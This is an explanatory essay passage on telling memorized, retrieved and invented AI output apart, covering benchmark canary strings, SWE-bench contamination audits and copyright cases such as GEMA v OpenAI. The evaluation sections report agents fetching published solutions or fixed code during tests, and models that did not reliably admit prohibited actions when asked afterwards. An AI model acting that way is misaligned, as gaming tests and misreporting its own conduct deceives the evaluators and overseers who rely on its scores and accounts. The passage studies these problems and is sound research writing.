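Outsiders would have even less evidence about most other developers' models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that other AI companies keep their system prompts private, though xAI has published one for its chatbot Grok. Without a published prompt, an outsider can't use its length to judge whether a recited document came from the context window.

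Uncertainty about a text's origin matters when the text seems to show misconduct. In roughly 40% of the 88 products, Lin and colleagues found at least one instruction that works against users' interests, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant". Publishing such a line would accuse the company falsely if a model had invented it, and the company could dismiss even a real line as an invention. The researchers propose that developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors, who would keep them confidential. Auditors could check training guidelines in the same way.

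A passage missing from a recited document may still have been in the training text. The published constitution is about two and a half times as long as Weiss's copy, and we can't tell from the copy alone whether Anthropic wrote the rest later or the model failed to recite it. Even when a recited guideline is genuine, the model may not follow it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in the constitution that Claude's behavior may not always match its ideals.

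If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can check recited text without asking the company. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared text generated by OLMo 2 13B with the examples Ai2 had used to train the model to follow instructions. One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic question that closely matched a training example but had different numbers in all four wrong answers. The pair's similarity was 0.70 on a measure based on edit distance and 0.99 on one based on meaning. The researchers estimate that matching by wording alone would miss at least nine-tenths of the training data they could recover. An auditor can learn a lot from such near-copies about the kinds of examples a developer used, but can't quote them as the developer's own words.

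## Benchmark markers and bug fixes quoted from memory

A canary string is a random identifier that researchers put in test files so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out of the training data. A model that has trained on the questions in a benchmark, or collection of tests, may score well from memory instead of skill. Researchers call this contamination. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the team behind BIG-bench, a large benchmark for language models, introduced canary strings in 2022.

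The BIG-bench string has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible strings. A random guess would match even the first eight digits only about once in four billion attempts. Because the digits are random, testers can calculate the chance of a correct guess and don't need matched controls.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the string. None of them could have done so by luck, but a chatbot could have looked it up. One tester asked Meta's chatbot for the string and noticed that it had searched the web. The tester then tried Llama 3.1 405B on a site for comparing models, hoping the site offered no tools, and the model gave the correct string. Because Meta publishes the weights, running the model offline would show whether it can produce the string from memory. Checking a closed model would require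 a tool log or a connection with the tools switched off.

Llama had said it had no specific knowledge of the string just before producing it. The tester also asked GPT-4o mini, which answered "0xB3D4C0FFEE". This answer is easy to recognize as made up because it has only ten digits and ends in "C0FFEE", an old programmers' joke.

### What a recited marker proves

A model that recites the string has trained on at least one document that contains it, but that document may not contain any test questions. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* that the string also appears in ordinary posts about AI.

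Many later benchmarks also made their own canaries by adding to the BIG-bench one, so the shared part doesn't show which benchmark a document came from. A model that can't recite the canary may still have trained on test questions that someone copied into a forum without it.

Google doesn't filter by canary string. Dave Orr, formerly of Google DeepMind and now at Anthropic, confirmed that Google instead searches its training data for the contents of the tests. This should catch copied questions with or without the string nearby, but it doesn't remove posts that contain only the string. Orr later wrote that the aim had been to explain Google's position, not defend it, and agreed that removing every document with the string would be better, though not sufficient.

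*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method misses material such as discussions of a question's answer, which a canary filter could easily remove. Without the training data, outsiders can't check how much gets through. Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that it does filter by canary. A line break or a missing hyphen may have hidden some copies of the string from an exact search.

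Researchers could learn more by giving each test file its own string and never printing that string anywhere else. A model that recited it would almost certainly have trained on that file or a copy of it.

### Words that are hard to guess

Ordinary prose has no canary string, but a surprising word can do a similar job. The surprisal of a word w is

I(w) = −log P(w | context)

A word with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. A random hexadecimal digit has 4 bits, so the 32 digits of the canary string have 128.

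Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, used such words to test models whose probabilities outsiders can't see. They used a small model, BERT, to pick out the words in a passage that were hard to predict. They then hid one of these words at a time and asked the model under test to fill the gap. One passage includes the words "both Jack and I sat perfectly still with our radar humming", where "Jack" and "radar" are hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. The researchers counted a passage from a book as memorized if the model restored at least two such words.

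They tried this on about 8,000 passages, half from popular books and half from books published after the models' training ended. With GPT-4, 82.6% of the passages that one version of the test flagged came from the popular books. When they instead asked GPT-4 to continue the passages and measured the overlap, the figure was 56.8%, and guessing would give about 50%.

The 82.6% depends on the even split between popular and new passages. The figures imply that the test flagged 64% of the popular passages and about 13% of the new ones. If only one passage in ten had been in the training data, about two-thirds of the flagged passages would be false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the new books also differ from the popular ones in age and fame.

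The test did less well on news. The researchers compared 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI with 100 newer CNN articles. They used other small models to discard words that could be guessed from general knowledge. The most precise version flagged 20 articles, of which 14 were from the *Times*. A result at least that good would happen by chance roughly one time in 20.

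The researchers got a clearer result when they deliberately contaminated GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published after the model's original training. The model restored 6.6% of the filtered words before the fine-tuning and 84.8% afterwards. This shows that the probes can detect a strong, recent trace of training data, but a question that appeared once among trillions of training tokens would leave a much fainter one.

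A larger model may easily predict a word to which BERT gives a low probability. On ARC, a school science test, GPT-4 filled the gap in "Which of these is produced during [MASK]?" with "photosynthesis". The researchers count this as slight evidence of contamination, but a model could have predicted the word from the usual content of school science tests.

### Three bug fixes compared with the originals

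Code raises the same problem, because a bug often has an obvious fix. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. For each bug, a model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. Hidden tests then check the result. The programmers' original patches have been public for years, so a model may have trained on them.

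OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this problem. For every task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the true patch in its context window and could have revealed it, another judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published, one for each tested model.

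| Model | What the prompt supplied | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of the bug report | The right new line, in the wrong place |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and a description of the change | The old code that the true patch deletes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number only | The right change to both affected lines |

GPT-5.2's task concerned a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that made it query its database even when a login attempt had no username. The true patch makes the login function stop if the username or the password is missing. GPT-5.2 wrote that condition exactly, and OpenAI describes its answer as the exact patch. But GPT-5.2 put the condition before the step where the function looks for a username under other names, such as an email field, so people who log in by email would be unable to log in. The true patch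 adds the condition after that step.

The prompt had already mentioned the missing username, so the model added only the check for a missing password. It may have remembered that check from the fix, but a programmer could easily think of it. The misplaced line suggests that the model was not reciting the patch as a whole. It also knew the file and the surrounding function, neither of which was in the prompt, and this is better evidence that it had memorized parts of Django.

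Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The code is too long and specific to have been guessed. The patch deletes those lines, which were already in the library, although OpenAI describes them as the change that the patch introduced. The answer therefore shows that the model remembered code from the project's repository, not that it remembered the fix. The model did say that the fix removed or changed the lines, but it could have inferred this from the prompt, which asked for the code that the fix changed. In a normal run of the benchmark, the model could have opened the file and read the lines.

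Gemini 3 Flash was given only the number of a task, which was to fix a rule in Django that let usernames end with a line break. The standard fix is to replace `$` with `\Z` in the rule's text pattern, because in Python `$` allows a final line break and `\Z` does not. Any competent model would suggest this after reading the bug report, but general knowledge of Python can't connect a task number with a bug about usernames. Gemini must have memorized that connection, though not necessarily from the benchmark, because the task number includes the number of the original change on GitHub, which hosts Django's code. Gemini also gave the correct line numbers, which suggests that it remembered the patch, although it could have worked them out if it remembered the short file.

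GPT-5.2 provided more consequential evidence while solving another Django task. The hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly requested in the bug report. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. The name is high-surprisal, and an otherwise correct repair would fail the tests without it. In a separate review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, engineers found that 35.5% had tests like this, which required details that a correct solution didn't need.

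### Looking for a control

GPT-5's repeated attempts make accidental matches more likely. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a simple fix on each attempt would have about a 79% chance of guessing it at least once in 15 independent attempts. GPT-5's questions could also lead the model towards the answer, and the leak judge might miss a subtle hint. A good control would ask the same questions about bugs that programmers fixed after the models' training ended.

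OpenAI ran its procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model produced a complete patch. This is only a loose control, because SWE-bench Pro was designed to have longer tasks, and a longer patch is harder to reproduce even if a model has trained on it. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks in either benchmark showed strong contamination.

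In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On bugs from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, no model did better than 53%.

Some reports mention the file, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those reports. The other projects may still be harder to navigate, so newer bugs from the same projects as the benchmark are a better control. The best score on those bugs was 68%. Most of the gap between 76% and 53% therefore seems to come from familiarity with the projects, which is real knowledge that would help with a new bug. The remaining eight points could come from memory of the benchmark's tasks, or from experts having removed tasks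 with vague descriptions.

The researchers then deleted whole functions from the files and asked models to rewrite them. For the best model, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the original on SWE-bench Verified, but only 18.2% on the newer bugs from the same projects. This is stronger evidence of memorization than the file names. But it doesn't show that the model memorized the fix itself, since much of a repaired function is usually older than the repair.

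Controlled training experiments show the effect of exposure more directly. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to small models' training data, and the models' scores rose.

### Agents that fetched the answers

An agent with tools and internet access may look up a fix instead of remembering it. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that it had searched its own logs for such cases. It found that GPT-5 had solved three hacking challenges by finding published solutions online. Solving one of these challenges requires finding a secret string, which works much like a canary. Models often tried to guess the string but never succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the code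 that already contained the fix.

By mid-2026, coding agents commonly retrieved known bug fixes during benchmark tests. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had an AI auditor read the logs of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Usually it found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In other runs it found the fix in the project's stored history, which the test environment should not have included.

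When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. An evaluator can see from a log that the model copied an answer, but not whether it needed to. The restricted score may still include fixes that the model remembered from training, which restricting its tools cannot remove.

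Anthropic found the same thing on a smaller scale with BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. Anthropic flagged 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Why the source of an answer matters for oversight

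Developers and governments use test scores to judge what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. OpenAI says such results inform its decisions about safety and releasing models. If a score partly reflects recall or retrieval, it overstates how well the model would handle a problem nobody has solved.

It can also distort the apparent rate of progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Cursor's standard setup showed a gain of 14.8 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Without access to the history or the web, the gain was 6.0 points. The standard scores therefore made the improvement in programming look more than twice as large as it was.

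Overstating a model's ability can encourage caution, but it may also lead people to rely on the model for security work that it can't do. The danger is greater when the test measures good behavior, because a model that has memorized the expected answers could look safer than it is. Flawed tests can also understate a model's ability by rejecting correct solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the company's February recommendation.

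Recall and retrieval are sometimes part of the risk, because a model that remembers a published method of attack, or finds one online, can use it against any system that is still vulnerable. An evaluator should count that success when testing whether a model could help an ordinary criminal, but not when testing whether it can discover new weaknesses. The score alone doesn't distinguish recall or retrieval from discovery, so the evaluator needs the logs and some test of memory.

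Asking the model is again a poor substitute. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that models often searched the internet for solutions during the institute's hacking tests. The models didn't reliably admit to prohibited or suspicious actions when researchers asked about them afterwards.

Secret questions prevent both recall and retrieval, as long as they stay secret. But an outside evaluator who tests a company's model usually has to send the questions to the company's computers. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others that uses cryptography to keep the questions confidential while a Gemini model answers them.

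## Song lyrics in a Munich court

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled that two OpenAI models contained unlawful copies of nine German song lyrics. The plaintiff was GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers. The songs include the pop hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski.

According to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. Some answers came from GPT-4 and others from custom agents (versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job) running on GPT-4o. The lawyers gave the court screenshots of the conversations.

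ChatGPT ran no web search for these answers, and the lawyers had switched search off in the agents. The judgment lists this among the undisputed facts. With search on, ChatGPT could have copied the lyrics from a website, as coding agents downloaded known bug fixes, and the screenshots would not have shown whether the lyrics were stored in the model's weights.

Even with search switched off, the lyrics could have come from uploaded files, which custom agents can also use. The lawyers had told the agents that they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly, but the quoted instructions contain no lyrics. OpenAI, which ran the servers, objected to these instructions but apparently never argued that the lyrics were in the context window. That would have been a much better defense, so retrieval is very unlikely, although a full log would have been stronger evidence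 than screenshots.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI argued that its models store no texts. It said that a lyric used in training contributes to the model's parameters, which reflect patterns in the whole dataset. With every earlier technology, it argued, even one that stores a file in scattered fragments, someone could identify the data that represented a particular work, but nobody can do this for a song in GPT-4. It added that the probability of a given sequence of words doesn't exist until the model processes a prompt.

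OpenAI also argued that the user causes the output, because the prompt starts and steers the process and OpenAI can't know in advance what the model will write. It said GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had made the agents less neutral by calling them lyrics experts. Nearly all the answers contained errors, which in OpenAI's view made them hallucinations and not reproductions.

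To show how a user can provoke an output, OpenAI gave the model a riddle with 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One task was to multiply 6 by 6. Another was to give the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the answers formed a sentence made of pieces from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

Finally, OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The EU's legislators knew that companies trained AI on huge amounts of data and wanted the exception to encourage new technology. OpenAI argued that the exception must therefore cover any copies that training leaves in a model, because otherwise a developer could lawfully gather texts for training and still break the law by training on them.

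### From the answers to the weights

Both sides agreed that the nine lyrics had been in the training data. The lawyers' questions included a title but no lyrics, and the models' answers contained recognizable lyrics, partly word for word. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models had memorized them.

OpenAI's riddle helped GEMA's case because it contains a disguised clue for every word of the answer, whereas a question about the chorus of "36 Grad" gives the model only the title. The court found GEMA's simple questions very different from such elaborate steering. The prompt that made Llama 2 write Jalen Brunson's remark had the same weakness as the riddle.

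The court did not decide how the weights store a lyric. It considered it enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the words. This reasoning is factually sound, since researchers measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama had memorized without knowing where in the weights any sentence was.

The court's comparison with an MP3 file is weaker. An MP3 file is legally a copy of the song even though it discards much of the recorded sound, but it plays back the whole song, while a language model returns some of its training texts and garbles or loses most of the others. In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' expert similarly described training as compressing the books into the model. Sag calls such descriptions "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading" in *The Fallacy of Compression*.

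The court relied on the agreed fact that the lyrics were in the training data. It is therefore misleading for Meese (2025) to write, in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, that comparing the lyrics with the model's answers convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data. For cases where the training data is unknown, the judgment cites studies that measure how certain a model is of its words. Such a measurement would still need matched controls.

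### Fifteen words from "Männer"

The shortest passage the court relied on is four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men"), totaling 15 words. That is probably far fewer than the 50 tokens researchers usually require when they have no controls.

Each line starts with the title word, so a model that knew the title and noticed the pattern could supply four of the 15 words. Suppose a model that had never seen the song would guess each of the other 11 words with a probability of 0.3, which is generous. It would get all 11 right with a probability of 0.3¹¹, or about two in a million. Even if GEMA's lawyers had tried 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.2%. The court was therefore probably right to rule out coincidence, even for the shortest passage.

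The figure of 0.3 is a guess, though, and the court didn't need to guess. GEMA could have asked the same questions about songs released after the models' training ended, ideally by the same songwriters, and counted the matching words. This would also have tested OpenAI's objection to the "lyrics expert" instruction. It may make a model more willing to answer, but it can't supply the words, so the agents should have produced confident but wrong lyrics for the new songs.

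### When part of the lyric is wrong

When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the chorus of "36 Grad", it gave all 25 words correctly, but it made up the first verse when they asked for that. The court still said that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely, though these answers don't show that. A chorus repeats, and people quote it more often than the verses, so a model could easily memorize it without the rest.

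GEMA said that the models contained every lyric in full and that the random choice of tokens introduced the errors. One could test this by asking for the verse with the temperature set to 0. If the true verse then appeared, GEMA would be right. If it didn't, the model might still have memorized the verse, but proving it would require comparing the verse's probabilities with those of unseen lyrics. The judgment mentions that OpenAI's API can return token probabilities, but it doesn't report such a test.

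The gap made little legal difference. The court found that copyright protects the chorus of "36 Grad" and the four lines of "Männer" on their own, and it prohibited OpenAI from copying the lyrics in whole or in part.

Errors don't prove that a model hasn't memorized a text. ChatGPT gave the chorus of Zuckowski's "Es schneit" three times in one answer, and the three versions differed only in punctuation and in the spelling of "gehn", which changed each time. OpenAI's point about hallucinations therefore holds for the invented verses but not for the chorus between them.

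Copyright law also uses a looser standard than memorization research. An output can infringe if the original parts of a work are recognizable in it, even if the wording has changed. GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* might meet that standard, although none of it counted as extracted. A finding that an output is recognizable therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized the exact words.

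### The ruling and the appeal

The court distinguished between preparing the training data and training the model when it considered the text-mining exception. The exception covers copies made to analyze texts, such as converting web pages into a format a computer can process. A lyric left in the finished model serves no further analysis, and OpenAI called such reproduction a "rare bug". The court added that if developers can't prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

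That fits the wording of the exception, which requires that the copy be made for text mining. But OpenAI's objection is still reasonable, since legislators who wanted to permit AI training are very unlikely to have meant to forbid it whenever it has an unavoidable side effect. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, says it remains unclear whether copyright law restricts AI training as such.

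The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the questions were simple and open, but accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output. It also refused to treat the lyrics as lawful quotations. In EU law, a quotation has to serve a purpose such as explaining a statement or defending an opinion, and the court held that a language model can't pursue one.

OpenAI has to stop copying the lyrics or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also has to pay damages and disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. OpenAI said the ban on copies inside its models would force it to shut down in Germany. The court refused a grace period, noting that OpenAI had known of GEMA's complaint for more than a year and had said a new model takes six months to train.

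The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich (case 6 U 3662/25 e). It was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when the regional court also ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the AI music company Suno, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). OpenAI had expected to wait about 18 months for the appeal to be heard, which would mean spring 2027.

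### Why the law cares how the model got the words

Two identical passages can have different legal consequences depending on how a model produced them.

| How the model got the words | Main legal question | Where it has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Is the model itself a copy? | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
| Retrieval | May the service fetch the text and display it? | *Like Company v Google*; suits against Perplexity and Cohere |
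| Lucky reconstruction | Did anyone copy the work at all? | OpenAI's defense in Munich |
| Invented quotation | Did the service attribute words falsely? | GEMA's rejected claim; suits against Perplexity and Cohere |

If a model that has memorized a text counts as a copy of it, the dispute covers the model itself as well as what users see. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta and Stability AI, is unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for creating one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask them to order the model destroyed, and filtering its outputs wouldn't answer that claim.

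A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used to train it. The two courts applied different laws, and Haviv (2026) observes that they also used different evidence, with the Munich court relying heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert testimony.

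If two people write the same line without knowing each other's work, neither has copied the other, and there may be no infringement. OpenAI argued that its models' answers were similarly independent, but the court rejected this because the lyrics were in the training data and in the models. The same defense could succeed for a short, conventional sentence. Proof that the developer trained on the sentence would weaken the defense, but the model might have produced the sentence even without training on it.

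GEMA lost only one substantive claim, that ChatGPT had falsely credited garbled lyrics to songwriters. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", ChatGPT had named the bands instead of the songwriters. The court treated the other garbled lyrics as altered versions of the songwriters' own work, but the right GEMA relied on protects people from being credited with someone else's work. The court also found the effects on the songwriters' professional reputations too mild. If ChatGPT had invented an entire song and credited it to Grönemeyer, the song would not count as an altered version of his own work, but the claim might still fail because the effect on his reputation was too mild.

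### A chatbot that fetched the article

In the EU case *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian press publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot displayed text partly identical to text on the publisher's website. A court near Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice about AI training and the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society called the request "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

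The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026) advised the Court to treat training and retrieval separately. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. But the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users, so the questions about retrieval were relevant.

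A chatbot that retrieves an article may make temporary technical copies while preparing its answer. Szpunar says that whether those copies are freely permitted depends on the circumstances. The answer has to be examined separately. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a service can infringe by scraping past a paywall or by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article. Facts from the article remain free to use.

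The Court of Justice was still deliberating after the opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it doesn't have to follow an advocate general. GEMA had asked the Munich court to refer its dispute to the Court of Justice, but the judges declined, partly because they were confident that the Hungarian case would clarify the law on training. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and doesn't answer the questions about training, the Munich appeal court will have only his non-binding analysis and may need to make its own reference.

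### The American cases

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. He still held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing text. Claims over pirated books survived, and Anthropic settled them for $1.5 billion. The ruling differed from Munich's partly because the courts applied different legal tests. Alsup asked whether the use as a whole was fair, while the German judges looked for an exception that covered the copy in the model.

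Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Even with prompts designed to extract text, Meta's expert couldn't get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria also faulted the plaintiffs for offering "no evidence" that Llama's outputs would dilute the market for their work. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* describes later attempts to supply such evidence from findings about memorization, including those in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

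One plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates, wrote *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the later census, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of that book. Much memorized text can't be extracted in practice, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's expert, and the two sides could support opposite claims with accurate numbers about Coates.

The complaint in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, included long passages of *Times* articles that GPT-4 had produced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had given the model parts of the articles. As in Munich, part of the dispute is whether the person asking provoked the output.

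The *Times* and other publishers also wanted to know what ordinary users receive from ChatGPT. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million randomly sampled conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would harm users' privacy and that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

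A sample that large can reveal rare events. If one conversation in a million contained a long passage from a newspaper, the sample should include about 20 such conversations. If the sample had none, the publishers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 6.7 million. This is good evidence about how often people receive such passages, and thus about harm to the market, but poor evidence about whether the weights store them, because filters may have blocked memorized text and most users never ask for an article. To separate recitation from retrieval, the publishers would also need the search results the model received.

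Retrieval is the main issue in the suits against Perplexity and the AI company Cohere. The publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* sued Perplexity in October 2024, and *The New York Times* sued it in December 2025. More than a dozen publishers sued Cohere in February 2025. The publishers allege that the services fetch articles and give readers copies or close summaries. They also allege that the services violate trademark law by attaching the publishers' names to invented text.

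The complaint against Cohere contains a clear example of such an invention. When asked for a *Guardian* article about the October 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, Cohere's chatbot produced one that confused the attack with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Copyright law offers little help here, because the *Guardian* never wrote the words. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the publishers' claims over the summaries and the false attributions. The ruling lets those claims proceed, but the publishers still have to prove them.

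### What an expert should have to show

Both sides in these lawsuits tend to make sweeping claims about memorization. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and concluded that such claims are greatly oversimplified, because substantial parts of some books can be extracted from some models.

An expert should therefore give results for the particular work in dispute. The usual measure is an average extraction rate over a whole dataset, but Cooper points out in *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models* that this doesn't fit the questions courts ask about specific works. If a model recites one novel in a collection of 1,000 and nothing from the rest, the average is close to zero, but the author of that novel has a strong case.

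The expert also has to say how hard it was to extract the text, since Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. The report should therefore disclose the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts, the failures and any filter the expert bypassed. A chorus produced by one plain question is much better evidence of a copy than a sentence that appears once in 100,000 attempts.

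An expert should also explain how researchers got a published number before relying on it. The Munich judges cited a 2021 study that had found more than 600 memorized passages in GPT-2. They reasonably used it to show that OpenAI had known about memorization for years, since OpenAI had confirmed the matches and one of its researchers was a co-author. But 600 shouldn't be treated as the total, because Carlini, who led the study, says it was meant to demonstrate a privacy risk and the team didn't look for more.

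The Munich court would count text as copied even when it is harder to extract than Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to allow. It held that a model can contain a copy even if perceiving the work requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. On that reading, text that no user could realistically obtain might still infringe. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the choice of standard could determine whether 68.5% of the book counts as copied or about 12%. An expert should report both figures and let the judge decide which is legally relevant.
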